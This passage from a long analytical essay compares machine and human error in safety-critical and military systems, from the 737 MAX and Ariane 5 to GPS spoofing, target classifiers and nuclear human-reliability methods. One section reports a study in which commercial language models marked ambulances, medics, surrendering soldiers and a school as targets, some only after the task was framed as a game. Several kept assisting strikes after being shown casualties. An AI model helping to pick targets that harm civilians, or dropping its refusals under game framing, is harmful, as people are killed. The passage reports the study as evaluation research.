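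Pilots were supposed to be the safeguard on the 737 MAX. The US National Transportation Safety Board examined the assumptions about pilots' responses in the aircraft's safety assessment, and how multiple alerts and indications affect pilots' performance. In September 2019 it made seven recommendations to the Federal Aviation Administration. A pilot who has to make sense of several warnings at once may well react later than one who faces a single, clearly labelled fault.

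A wrong assumption about how often people correct failures can greatly distort an estimate of risk, even if every figure about the hardware is right. If analysts assume that pilots will correct 99% of sensor failures but pilots correct only half, 50 in 100 failures go uncorrected instead of one, and the danger is 50 times what the analysts calculated.

Investigators disagreed about how much blame the Ethiopian crew deserved. Ethiopia's accident bureau named MCAS alone as the probable cause, according to AVweb's *NTSB Challenges Ethiopian Aviation Authority On Max Crash Final Report*. The NTSB accepted that MCAS had pushed the nose down, but wanted the probable cause to include the crew's inadequate use of the manual electric trim and their handling of engine thrust. It said the crew could have recovered the aircraft by following existing procedures.

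Even if the NTSB was right about this flight, a recovery that is possible in theory may be unlikely when a crew faces many alarms at once. The safety of the fleet depended on how many ordinary crews would recover. Mica Endsley, a human-factors specialist, told a congressional committee that both the NTSB and an international panel of regulators had pointed to neglect of human factors. On that view, the designers should have foreseen at least part of the crew's error.

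### The steering controls of the USS John S. McCain

Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the American destroyer *John S. McCain* was overtaking the tanker *Alnic MC* in the busy Singapore Strait. At 5:19 the commanding officer saw that the helmsman was having trouble holding the course while also adjusting the speed, and ordered the sailor at the next station, the lee helm, to take over the throttles. While carrying out the order, a member of the watch unknowingly transferred the steering as well. The helmsman found that his controls had no effect and reported a loss of steering.

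The US Navy's investigation report, *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports*, describes what followed. The helmsman had been holding the rudder one to four degrees to the right to stay on course. The transfer centred the rudder, and the ship began to turn left. The commanding officer ordered a lower speed, but nobody had linked the two throttles, so the lee helmsman slowed only the left propeller. The right one kept driving the ship at 20 knots for another 68 seconds, which tightened the turn. The crew regained control about three minutes after the helmsman's report, too late to avoid the tanker. The ships collided at 5:24. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured.

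In its October 2017 report, the Navy gave three causes for the *McCain* collision: the crew lost track of the situation, broke navigation rules and didn't know their equipment well enough. The Navy noted that "steering was never physically lost". If a program fails only when it departs from its specification, the ship's software did not fail.

In *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019), the NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the Navy's poor oversight of the ship, which had led to inadequate training and procedures. The crew's errors contributed, as did the steering system's backup manual mode, which removed a safeguard against accidental transfers of steering control.

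The NTSB found that the design of the touch-screen controls "increased the likelihood of the operator errors that led to the collision", one of 27 findings reprinted in the boating magazine PassageMaker. The written procedures did not explain how to transfer control between stations, and several sailors, including the lee helmsman, were acutely fatigued. The crew could still have restored control, and probably prevented the collision, by pressing an emergency button when the steering seemed to fail.

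In *Machine Failing*, Ding blames the design more than the NTSB does. He reports that the commander had got used to the backup mode partly because he could not understand some of the automated functions during sea trials. Crews told the Navy that they regularly disabled the touch screen to avoid moving the rudder by accident. The people who modernised the controls had not consulted the Navy's experts on designing equipment for human use. After the collision, the Navy dismissed the ship's top officers, while the organisations responsible for the software faced no comparable penalty. The commander pleaded guilty to negligence in May 2018, according to Professional Mariner.

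The shipping news site gCaptain pointed out that the system had operated for years without a major incident. That record makes it hard to say the controls were bound to cause a collision. A confusing control makes the same slip more likely on every ship that has it, especially when the sailors are tired or badly trained, whereas the Patriot's clock caused a failure every time a battery had run long enough. Investigators who examine only one ship will see one sailor's mistake and may miss a pattern that would show up across a fleet.

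### When the spare fails too

Engineers often protect a vital system by installing a spare. Suppose each of two units fails on one mission in 1,000, for unrelated reasons. They will both fail on the same mission only once in a million. A common-cause failure, in which one fault disables both, spoils this calculation. If *p* is the chance that one unit fails, and *β* the share of its failures that come from a shared cause, then approximately:

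chance that both fail = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

When *p* is one in 1,000 and *β* is a tenth, both units fail about once in 10,000 missions, 100 times the rate that the simple calculation gives. For defects in two computers that run the same program on the same data, *β* is close to 1, because a defect that stops one will also stop the other. The spare will still help if a component overheats in one of them.

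On 4 June 1996, the same software defect shut down both the main and backup inertial reference units on the first Ariane 5, a European space rocket. The University of Texas' *Disasters due to rounding error* recounts that the rocket flew normally for 36 seconds, then veered off course and destroyed itself. The two units, which measured the rocket's position and motion, were identical. Both ran software from the earlier Ariane 4, and both shut down when it had to store a number too large for the space reserved for it, leaving the rocket without guidance.

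An obvious remedy is N-version programming, in which several teams write a program to the same specification and the system compares the results. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the software-engineering blog The Shape of Code, dates the first proposal for this method to 1978. With three programs, the system accepts any answer that at least two of them share. If each program is wrong on one input in 1,000, and their errors are independent, at least two will be wrong on the same input in only about three cases in a million.

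In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published a test of whether errors in different versions of a program are independent. According to the engineer Jack Ganssle, 27 programmers each wrote a version of the same program from the same requirements, and each version went through a million automated tests. If every version had failed at random on one test in 10,000, two or more would have failed together on only three or four of the million tests.

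In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson reported that the individual programs were extremely reliable but failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. They rejected the assumption of independence at the 99% confidence level. One likely reason is that programmers tend to find the same parts of a problem difficult.

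The result comes from one programming problem, and advocates of the method disputed it. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these advocates of misdescribing the work. The original paper advised engineers to use extra versions with care and to allow for shared errors when estimating reliability. It did not conclude that extra versions are useless. Three versions may still fail less often than one, but probably more often than once in several hundred thousand inputs.

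Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, for critical systems that require an extremely low failure rate, experiments cannot justify the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Extra versions also don't correct a mistake in the specification. If 27 teams had faithfully implemented Boeing's requirements for MCAS, all 27 programs would have pushed the plane's nose down in response to a false reading from one sensor.

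Cost used to discourage people from writing several versions of the same program. The Shape of Code reports that interest has revived because language models have made programs much cheaper to write. But if one model writes all the versions, they may share that model's typical mistakes.

### The Airbus recall

On 28 November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) ordered airlines to replace a version of the flight-control software on A320-family aircraft before their next flight. The software, L104, ran on the elevator aileron computer, which controls surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft. One A320 had pitched down without a command from the pilots. In *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency order the following July, EASA wrote that the autopilot had stayed on and the aircraft had lost only a little altitude. In the worst case, though, such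 a movement could overload the aircraft's structure. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) imposed similar requirements in the United States.

Airbus attributed the problem to the sun, warning that "intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls", according to Runway Girl Network's *EASA issues Emergency AD for software fix on A320 Family aircraft*. In its alert to airlines, *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), Airbus wrote that the vulnerability was limited to one type of computer running L104 and that earlier software versions were not affected. This suggests that the older software could cope with radiation that the new version could not.

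EASA was more cautious in its July directive, describing a malfunction of the computer only as a "possible contributing factor" and not mentioning radiation or fleet size. The widely reported figure of around 6,000 aircraft appears in ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025) and is best treated as a press estimate.

Each aircraft had two of these computers, and Airbus told airlines to change the software on both. Two computers running L104 had the same weakness, but they would not necessarily fail together. Radiation that corrupts data in one computer may not affect the other, and an aircraft elsewhere may receive much less radiation.

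Copies of a system must share a trigger as well as a defect to fail at the same moment. On Ariane 5, both units received nearly the same data at nearly the same time, so both failed. Patriot batteries with the same clock defect could reach the dangerous run time at different times, depending on when their crews had last switched them off. The damage a defect could do to an army in one night therefore depends on how many of its batteries could encounter the trigger that night.

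### Removing a defect from every copy

The speed of the A320 repair supports the view that people are the weaker part of the system, since nobody could retrain thousands of pilots as quickly. Airbus estimated that the software change would take three hours of labour per aircraft. ch-aviation reported that airlines could make the change between flights and had until 30 November, two days after the order.

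The speed of repair can matter more than the initial failure rate. If 100 batteries share a defect, and each encounters the conditions that trigger it once in 200 days on average, the army will suffer about one failure every two days. If it repairs all the batteries within ten days, it can expect about five failures and then no more from that defect. If 100 crews instead make an equally serious error at the same rate, they will cause about 180 failures in a year. Training that halves their error rate will still leave about 90 failures a year.

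The comparison favours the machine only if engineers find the cause quickly and deliver a sound repair. At Dhahran the repair existed nine days before the attack, but the officials who sent it didn't know how urgent it was. Installing an update also took a Patriot battery out of service for at least one to two hours, so a commander had to weigh the repair against the risk of an attack while the battery was down.

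Repairs to screens and controls can take far longer. After the *McCain* collision, the Navy announced that it would replace touch screens on its destroyers with mechanical controls, but it did not plan to start until the summer of 2020, three years after the accident. Until then, preventing a repeat depended largely on the crews. The NTSB recommended that crews use the computer-assisted steering modes except in emergencies, and asked the Navy to give them better instructions, training and rest.

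An update can also spread a new defect as quickly as it removes an old one. The A320 repair consisted largely of undoing a recent update. The Patriot's clock error became dangerous when programmers improved the time conversion in some parts of the software but not in others. The Army modified the Patriot software six times during the conflict, and each change could correct or introduce a fault in every battery.

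Fast repair does not prevent repeated failures if the trigger reaches every copy of the software before anyone understands the first failure. If all 100 batteries in the example encountered the trigger on the same night, all 100 would fail unless someone noticed the error during the attack and could override the software.

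## Spoofed sensors and misclassified targets

A system can also fail when its code works as intended but its information about its surroundings is wrong. A navigation receiver may correctly process signals that an enemy has faked, and so report the wrong position. Recognition software may process a photograph as designed and still label an ambulance as an armoured vehicle. Engineers will find no faulty code to repair in either case, and an enemy may be able to cause such errors at will.

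### How a false signal moves a ship

A navigation satellite broadcasts the time and its own position. The receiver compares the time in the signal with its own clock and multiplies the difference by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. The receiver's clock is never quite right, so each result contains an error, which is the same for every satellite:

measured distance = true distance + c × b

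Here *c* is the speed of light and *b* is how far the receiver's clock runs ahead. The receiver has to work out *b* as well as its own three coordinates, so it needs four satellites, the number given in Yachting Monthly's *Navigating blind*.

Light travels 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so a small change in a signal's arrival time can move the calculated position a long way. But delaying all four signals equally does not change the calculated position, because the receiver treats the shared delay as clock error. To make a ship appear at a false location, a spoofer must give each signal the delay it would have there.

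One transmitter sending false navigation signals can make ships scattered across a bay appear at the same spot on the map. All the signals reach a given ship along the same path, so a greater distance delays them all by the same amount. The ship's receiver treats that extra delay as clock error and calculates the same false position as the others.

Real satellite signals are very weak by the time they reach Earth, and a jammer can drown them out with radio noise. Spoofing, which feeds the receiver false signals, often begins with jamming. Ramsey Faragher, the head of the Royal Institute of Navigation in London, told Yachting Monthly that the noise first makes a receiver lose the real satellites. It then searches for anything that resembles their signals, finds the spoofer's stronger ones and starts using them.

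Militaries interfere with GPS signals to turn away drones and missiles, but the interference also affects civilian ships nearby. *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming* (Hunt, 2026), a CNN report, says that within a day of the first US-Israeli strikes on Iran, navigation systems showed ships at airports, at a nuclear power plant and on Iranian land. Windward, a shipping intelligence firm, counted more than 1,100 commercial ships with disrupted navigation on 28 February 2026. Lloyd's List Intelligence counted only 655 affected vessels, in 1,735 incidents, between the start of the war and 3 March, so the two firms probably defined interference differently. Both counts combine jamming with spoofing.

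A spoofing transmitter reaches every vulnerable receiver in range at once, so it can produce a common-cause failure among machines that have no faults. The Patriot's clock defect, by contrast, could affect different batteries on different days.

In May 2025, the container ship *MSC Antonia* was in the Red Sea when its displays showed it jumping hundreds of miles south and then moving in a new direction. According to Down To Earth's *When GPS lies at sea*, by a maritime systems researcher, the crew became disoriented and the ship ran aground. The accident caused millions of dollars in damage, and salvage took more than five weeks. Faragher attributed two groundings and one collision in 2025 to satellite interference, and estimated their total cost at about $100 million.

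A jump of hundreds of miles is easy to notice, so the *Antonia*'s crew may well have realised that the position was false. But knowing this wouldn't have given them their true position, and near a coast they had little room for error. Down To Earth adds that merchant crews often lack training and procedures for such incidents.

### Checking one sensor against another

A crew can check a satellite position by dead reckoning, which means estimating where the ship is from its last reliable position, its speed and heading, and the time elapsed. A ship making 15 knots covers about 460 metres in a minute, so a satellite position that moves 50 kilometres in that time is false.

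Such jumps appeared off Los Angeles late on 29 January 2026. One container ship's track showed it briefly exceeding 100 knots. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) matched the ships' tracks with aircraft reports and readings from fixed stations on land from the same hour. Seven ships had also reported by radio that they had lost GPS. These independent records make the case better documented than that of the *Antonia*, though all the ships reached port safely.

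Haley and Goward considered the jumps consistent with spoofing, but the local harbour safety committee's minutes give a GPS test as the likely cause, so there may have been no attacker. A crew can discover that their ship's reported position is wrong without knowing whether an enemy, a test or a broken receiver caused the error.

A careful attacker shifts the false position gradually. Suppose a ship's computer sounds an alarm when the satellite and dead-reckoned positions differ by 500 metres, and the crew restarts the dead reckoning from the satellite position every ten minutes. A false signal that moves the satellite position sideways at half a metre per second creates a difference of only 300 metres before each restart, so the alarm does not sound. After an hour the ship is 1.8 kilometres from its displayed position. An alarm set at 200 metres would catch this, but an ordinary current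 of two-thirds of a knot would also set it off.

Radar is a better check, because it measures the distance to a headland without using satellites. Some other bridge instruments only appear to be independent. Ships broadcast their positions to one another through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which normally gets them from the satellite receiver. A navigator who checks his own false position against his neighbours' AIS positions may be comparing one spoofed reading with another. Michelle Wiese Bockmann, an analyst at Windward, told Hunt that collision avoidance was "the whole point of AIS".

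A drone over open water at night has fewer ways to check its satellite position. It can carry inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and need no outside signal, but their errors grow with time. Over land, a drone can compare the ground below with stored pictures. It then doesn't need satellites, but it depends on software that recognises what the camera sees.

### From pixels to a score

A computer receives an image as a grid of numbers that give the brightness and colour of each pixel. A classifier multiplies these numbers by weights and adds up the products, then repeats the process on the sums many times until it has one raw score for each kind of object it can identify. The computer, not a programmer, sets the weights during training by going through many labelled pictures and adjusting the weights so that the right label scores higher.

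A standard formula then turns the raw scores into shares that add up to 1. If *z* is the raw score for a label, then:

confidence in a label = e^z for that label ÷ the sum of e^z for all labels

Suppose the software can classify an image only as a tank, a truck or an ambulance, and gives an image raw scores of 4, 1 and 0 for those classes. Its confidence that the image shows a tank is then about 94%.

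This figure is only the tank's share of a total, though it looks like the chance that the object is a tank. If training had doubled every raw score, the software would pick the same labels and make the same mistakes, but here, with scores of 8, 2 and 0, it would report a confidence of 99.7%. The formula also divides the whole 100% among tank, truck and ambulance even when the image shows something the software has no label for, such as a haystack.

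Engineers can check a classifier's confidence scores by collecting all the images that score about 90% and counting how many labels are right. If only 70% are, they can adjust the formula that produces the scores, but the adjustment holds only for similar images. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) describes the common practice of splitting one dataset at random into training and test sets. Both sets then contain much the same weather, terrain and vehicles, so a good test result is weak evidence of how the system will perform elsewhere.

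How often a label is right also depends on the mix of objects, as it did for the airfield's alarms. If software labels 90% of tanks and 90% of trucks correctly, nine in ten of its "tank" labels will be right in a test with equal numbers of each. On a road with 99 trucks for every tank, only one in 12 will be right.

### Snow, nets and old training data

Bad weather and camouflage change the classifier's input. Fog reduces the contrast between a vehicle and the ground, snow covers its colour and some of its edges, and a net breaks up its outline. Terrain can matter even when the vehicle is in plain view. If every tank in the training pictures stood in a summer field, the classifier's score may depend partly on the field, in which case a tank on a city street will score lower.

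This problem is much older than the current software. *Sensing the Threat 2026* (Special Competitive Studies Project, 2026) describes the target recognition programs of the 1980s and 1990s as sensitive to weather, lighting and terrain. Colijn and Podar add that a long war may make a classifier out of date, for instance when soldiers change their uniforms. They explain why accuracy should fall but don't measure by how much.

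According to Military Times, Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, told Defense One in 2021 that an experimental targeting tool had reported 90% confidence but was right about 25% of the time in real conditions.

The tool's confidence implied ten mistakes in every 100 labels, but it made about 75. To save time, analysts often check only the labels to which the software assigns low confidence. If most of this tool's labels had a confidence near 90%, sending only those below 80% to an analyst would have caught few of the mistakes.

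Simpson blamed the people who had trained the tool on the wrong data, and said it was "not the algorithm's fault". His figures describe one experimental program five years ago, so they aren't an error rate for targeting software in general, but they show how much a program's confidence can differ from its accuracy.

The Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, is the Pentagon's main targeting platform. Its models classify objects and attach a confidence score to each possible detection, according to Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*. Maven correctly identified objects roughly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024. Its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Military Times repeated these figures in 2026 but gave no score for analysts in the same conditions. People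 also see less in fog, so the analysts' lead there could be larger or smaller than 24 percentage points.

A single accuracy figure also combines misses, which let enemies escape, with false alarms, which may kill civilians. For example, a program that overlooks 40 of 100 tanks and one that mistakes 40 of 100 tractors for tanks could both score 60%.

The Maven figures support having a person check the machine, but they are at least two years old. Military Times reported that by the time of the war with Iran, the platform included Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose AI model, which ranked targets by importance. Maven may have improved since 2024, or the new parts may have brought new errors. *Testing the Limits* (2026), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, argues that the military has adopted such models much faster than it can test them for real conditions.

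### The Vals AI tests of November 2026

*Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), a study by Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov for the San Francisco evaluation company Vals AI, tested whether newer commercial AI models would help select targets. It covered 14 models, according to Albeu's Albanian news report *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët*. Unlike the classifiers described above, these are general-purpose language models that also accept images.

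For the first test, the researchers built a 3D computer scene of a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine, with trenches, villages, armoured vehicles, soldiers, civilians, journalists and medics. They placed almost 200 camera views in the scene to represent what attack, bomber and observer drones would see, and used an image model to make the pictures more realistic. They also used some real drone footage from YouTube. The models being tested had to mark military targets in the pictures.

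NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro marked at least one target in 79% of its responses, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 71%. Some models rarely marked targets until the researchers told them it was a game. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, for example, rose from 6% to 92%, according to Albeu.

Those percentages measure willingness rather than error, since marking a tank in a battlefield picture is not a mistake. But the models also misclassified targets. Opus 5.5 drew boxes around ambulances, medical staff and, in one scene, 14 civilians. Several models marked soldiers who were surrendering. Vals AI reports that models often targeted such people and vehicles, but it did not specifically evaluate targeting accuracy, so its results can't be compared with Maven's 60%.

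The satellite test comes closer to measuring an error. It used public photographs from 2024 and 2025 of Minab in Iran. A primary school there, which a US strike hit in February 2026, stands beside a military compound, and a wall had separated the two for years. The researchers asked for military targets and counted the school as marked if a box covered the building or a point fell inside its outline, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* explains.

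Opus 5.5 marked the school in 22 of 32 trials (69%), according to the Romanian report *Inteligența artificială ar putea încurca civilii cu țintele militare* from Știrile ProTV. When the researchers described the task as a game, it did so in 23 of 32. The one-trial difference isn't meaningful, because even if the trials were independent, 22 of 32 would be compatible with a true rate from about 51% to 82%. All the trials also used the same school, which was in an unusual position, so they can't show how often the model would mistake other schools for military buildings.

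OpenAI's three models never marked the school when asked plainly, but they marked it in 28%, 41% and 34% of trials when the task was presented as a game. They may have avoided the error on the plain request more because they tended to refuse than because they identified targets more accurately. A military would presumably remove that tendency from a targeting tool, which might expose errors that the refusals had hidden.

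In the remaining test, models surveyed a battlefield and reported whether people were visible. A strike followed each report of people, and the model then received a picture of the casualties. Most models continued the task. This is troubling, but correctly reporting people is not a misclassification.

The results also varied between versions. NDTV reports that Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, marked at least one target in 6% of satellite responses, while Opus 5.5 did so in 92%. The figure for xAI's Grok fell from 44% to 13% over the same period. An army that tested one version could not rely on those results after installing the next.

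Anthropic called the outcomes unacceptable and said it was building further safeguards. It also said that "today's frontier AI systems are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", according to IBTimes UK. The researchers tested public models, and companies may supply different ones to armed forces. They didn't ask the models to make decisions to strike, which the models usually refuse to do.

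General-purpose models are also too slow and need too much computing power to steer most drones in real time. UA.News' *Vals startup finds AI can be induced to label civilians as targets* reports that the researchers saw a more immediate risk in people using the models to label large amounts of combat video to train smaller, faster targeting programs. Bo's concern about the labeller's mistake would then apply on a much larger scale. If a model labels ambulances as military vehicles, every drone trained on its labels may make the same error, and the drones' operators may never learn where it came from.

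### Whether an enemy can cause errors at will

An enemy who wants to fool a classifier has one method that hardly affects people. In laboratories, researchers have changed images so slightly that a person sees no difference and the software picks another label. The arithmetic is simple if the raw scores are plain weighted sums. In the earlier example, "tank" led "truck" by 3 points. Suppose the image has 10,000 pixels, and changing any one of them from black to white would move that lead by 0.01 up or down. A change of 3% of the brightness range in every pixel, each in the harmful direction, removes the whole lead:

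10,000 × 0.01 × 0.03 = 3

Slightly more makes the tank a truck. The person sees a picture that is 3% lighter in some places and 3% darker in others.

This is much harder on a battlefield. The enemy can paint a tank but can't control each pixel in the drone's camera image, and the pattern has to work from many distances and angles and in changing light. The enemy also needs to know the model's weights or have a copy of the software to test patterns on. The enemy might get a copy from a captured drone, and a pattern that fools that drone would probably fool others running the same software in similar conditions.

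Armies originally developed decoys and camouflage to fool people, and these don't always fool software. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* credits AI recognition with countering decoys and camouflage that can deceive the human eye. But Ihor Matviyuk, whose company Aero Center builds semi-autonomous drones in Ukraine, told Military Times that automatic targeting finds fewer than half of the targets, "because they are all still camouflaged". He recommended it for large offensives in which vehicles are in the open. Matviyuk sells such drones, so he has no obvious reason to understate what they can do. Neither source compares people and software on the same hidden vehicles, so it is unclear whether camouflage fools people or software more often.

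The effect of a decoy depends on how well the attacker can tell it from a real target. Suppose an enemy parks 10 missile launchers and 30 decoys in a district. An attacker who can't distinguish them will waste three drones in four. A person or program that accepts 80% of the launchers and 20% of the decoys will pick 8 launchers and 6 decoys, so 57% of the targets will be real. If the enemy improves the decoys until the same person or program accepts 60% of them, the targets will be 8 launchers and 18 decoys, and only 31% will be real.

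A human check helps most against tricks that fool only the machine. A pilot watching the video could notice that a "truck" with an odd paint pattern has a gun barrel. A good plywood decoy of a launcher may fool both the pilot and the software. The pilot has a better chance of spotting it if he knows something the camera doesn't show, such as that the launcher hasn't moved for a week.

Spoofed navigation signals can fool a drone's remote operator as well, because the operator may have only the drone's camera and reported position to tell where it is.

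How long a trick keeps working depends partly on whether the deceived side discovers it. An attacker who hits a plywood launcher may see the splinters in video from a second drone, and can add the images to the software's training data. When the software overlooks a camouflaged tank, the attacker has no such image to add. Engineers can't easily learn from misses that nobody has noticed, so camouflage may keep working for months after it first succeeds. People have the same difficulty, but a patrol that later finds the tank can tell the pilots at once, while the software must be retrained.

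CSIS says that recognition models in Ukraine need continuous updates with real-world data because enemies keep improving their methods of evasion. Updates can defeat a particular decoy, but retraining doesn't give the camera more information. If engineers reject decoys simply by raising the score required to identify a launcher, the software will also reject more real launchers, so good decoys will help the enemy hide some of the real ones.

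Satellite spoofing still works even though specialists have known of the weakness for decades. Interference had troubled shipping since Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, yet it still disrupted hundreds of ships in the first days of the Iran war. Retraining a crew or correcting a program won't fix a receiver that can't distinguish a true signal from a false one, so owners have to fit better receivers or separate sensors on each ship. *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026), from RNTF, a foundation concerned with resilient navigation, reports that a Georgia Tech study of 367,000 ships found spoofing concentrated in 22 areas.

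Causing some error is also much easier than causing a particular one. A jammer can make a drone lose its way without controlling where it goes, and a net can hide a tank without making anything else look like one. To bring about the mass fratricide that Scharre fears, an enemy would have to make a defender's own aircraft look hostile to many weapons at once. No one managed this in any of the cases above. Faragher mentioned, only as speculation, that Iran had caused a particular error by using spoofing to make crews believe they were still outside its waters when they had entered them.

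Weapons that keep learning after deployment might recognise new tricks sooner, but an enemy could also influence what they learn. Ayeza Areej, a researcher in Islamabad, warns in Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* that an adversary could use camouflage, deception and electronic warfare to distort what such a system observes and how it adapts. For instance, an enemy might drive harmless trucks painted like its launchers past the system's cameras until the software stopped treating the paint as a sign of danger. This risk lies mostly in the future. Areej notes that the recent cases she discusses, including a drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, did not involve weapons adapting to battlefield data.

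## How and how often human operators err

Crews can make serious mistakes even when every sensor works and nobody is trying to deceive them. The experiments Heller cites don't show how often this happens. Engineers at nuclear and chemical plants have needed error rates for decades, because they have to include operators' mistakes when they calculate the chance of an accident.

### Errors per opportunity

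The basic measure is the human error probability, or HEP:

HEP = number of errors on a task ÷ number of opportunities to make one

If operators read a gauge 1,000 times and misread it three times, the human error probability (HEP) is 0.003. The opportunities for error are usually harder to count than the errors. Plants record mistakes that cause trouble, but seldom how often someone did the same job correctly, and operators who correct their own slips may never mention them. Serious emergencies are too rare to provide much data.

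Engineers estimate most probabilities of operator error. The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann set out in a 1983 handbook, divides a job into small steps. An analyst looks up the usual error probability for each step, adjusts it for conditions such as stress, and combines the results. If an operator misreads a gauge three times in 1,000 and turns the wrong valve once in 1,000, the job goes wrong about four times in 1,000 unless someone catches the error.

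THERP also recognises that a colleague who checks the work may make the same mistake. It has five levels of dependence between two people, from none to complete. If *N* is the chance that the colleague would make the error when working alone, then at the "high" level:

chance that the colleague errs too = (1 + N) ÷ 2

If *N* is one in 100, the colleague repeats the first person's error about half the time. Both people will then be wrong in about one in 200 cases, compared with one in 10,000 if their errors were independent.

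The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), which Jeremy Williams developed in Britain in the 1980s, estimates the probability of error for a task as a whole. The analyst chooses the closest of several general types of task, each with a typical error probability, then adjusts for conditions that make mistakes more likely. Each condition has a maximum multiplier, and the analyst judges how much of its effect applies. A routine, well-practised, rapid task starts with an error probability of 0.02, which a shortage of time can multiply by up to 11. An analyst who thinks half of that effect applies uses a multiplier of (11 − 1) × 0.5 + 1, or 6, and gets 0.12, while one who thinks a fifth applies uses 3 and gets 0.06.

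### A SPAR-H estimate

A third method, SPAR-H, is simpler to use. Its manual, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 2005, divides an operator's work into diagnosis (working out what is happening) and action (carrying out the response). The starting error probability is 0.01 for a diagnosis and 0.001 for an action. The analyst multiplies this by a factor for each of eight conditions: available time, stress, complexity, training and experience, procedures, the design of displays and controls, fitness for duty, and how the organisation runs its work.

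Suppose operators have to diagnose a fault in about two-thirds of the time they would normally need, under high stress, and the problem is highly complex. The manual's multipliers are:

| Condition | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| Barely adequate time | 10 |
| High stress | 2 |
| High complexity | 5 |
| All three together | 100 |

Multiplying 0.01 by 100 gives 1, which would mean that every crew fails. One more bad condition would push the result above 1, which is impossible for a probability. When three or more conditions are unfavourable, the manual therefore uses a correction. If *N* is the starting value and *M* the combined multiplier, then:

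HEP = (N × M) ÷ (N × (M − 1) + 1)

In this case:

HEP = (0.01 × 100) ÷ (0.01 × 99 + 1) = 1 ÷ 1.99 ≈ 0.50

The correction amounts to multiplying the odds of an error instead of its probability. A probability of 0.01 means odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying those odds by 100 gives 100 to 99, just over even. The probability stays below 1 however large the multiplier is.

On this estimate, a crew that gets 99 out of 100 diagnoses right under ordinary conditions would get only about half right under pressure. Nobody has shown that multipliers meant for reactor operators apply to missile crews, but the example illustrates why a good record in quiet conditions may be a poor guide to performance in combat.

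The manual's multiplier for missing or misleading displays is 50, compared with 2 for high stress. Adding a misleading display to the example raises the combined multiplier to 5,000 and the error probability to 0.98. The probability of human error in SPAR-H therefore depends heavily on the equipment, even for the same operator.

### How the estimates compare with real crews

The multipliers look more precise than they are. *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* notes that the method's main documents don't clearly explain where the numbers came from. Most of them can be traced to THERP, so agreement between SPAR-H and THERP about a task is only weak evidence that both are right.

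A better test is to compare the predictions with what operators do. In the International Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Empirical Study, 14 licensed crews responded to accident scenarios in a reactor simulator in Halden, Norway. Analysts using different methods predicted how the crews would perform, without knowing the results. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, wanted to learn the strengths and weaknesses of each method and published the final report in 2014.

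The match was poor. *Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a conference paper that reviews the study, reports that the estimates were too low in one accident scenario and too high in another. It puts the spread of the results at "close to three digits", which probably means a factor approaching 1,000. The analysis also depended heavily on the analyst's knowledge and experience, because the methods gave too little guidance.

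Fourteen crews are too few to test a small human error probability (HEP) directly. If the true HEP for a task is 0.01, there is an 87% chance that none of the 14 crews will fail. If it is 0.001, the chance is 99%. A test in which every crew succeeds can therefore hardly distinguish these two values, and it wouldn't rule out an HEP as high as 0.15. The simulator is more informative about difficult situations, in which several crews fail.

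Engineers also disagree about how to combine the conditions. SPAR-H multiplies them, which gave a combined multiplier of 100 in the example. If each condition added its own extra risk, the multiplier would be 1 + 9 + 1 + 4, or 15, and the HEP would be 0.15 instead of 0.50. The NRC has paid PNNL, a US national laboratory, to examine the technical basis for how IDHEAS-ECA, one of the NRC's newer methods, adjusts error probabilities for working conditions.

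THERP, HEART and SPAR-H are still useful for finding out what makes errors likely, which may be all an engineer needs to know when deciding whether to improve a display or lengthen a warning time. But they don't provide good enough evidence to claim that crews err in exactly 1% of engagements, particularly for comparison with a machine's error rate.

### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* was in Iranian waters in the Strait of Hormuz, investigating reports that Iranian speedboats were attacking merchant ships. Its crew mistook an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, for an Iranian F-14 fighter. They fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

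The *Vincennes* had Aegis, a combat system that automated much of the tracking and classifying of aircraft. The Navy's inquiry found that Aegis had given the crew accurate data showing that the aircraft was climbing, as an airliner would after take-off, but the crew reported that it was descending towards the ship, as an attacker might. The decision to fire came about four minutes after the aircraft appeared on radar.

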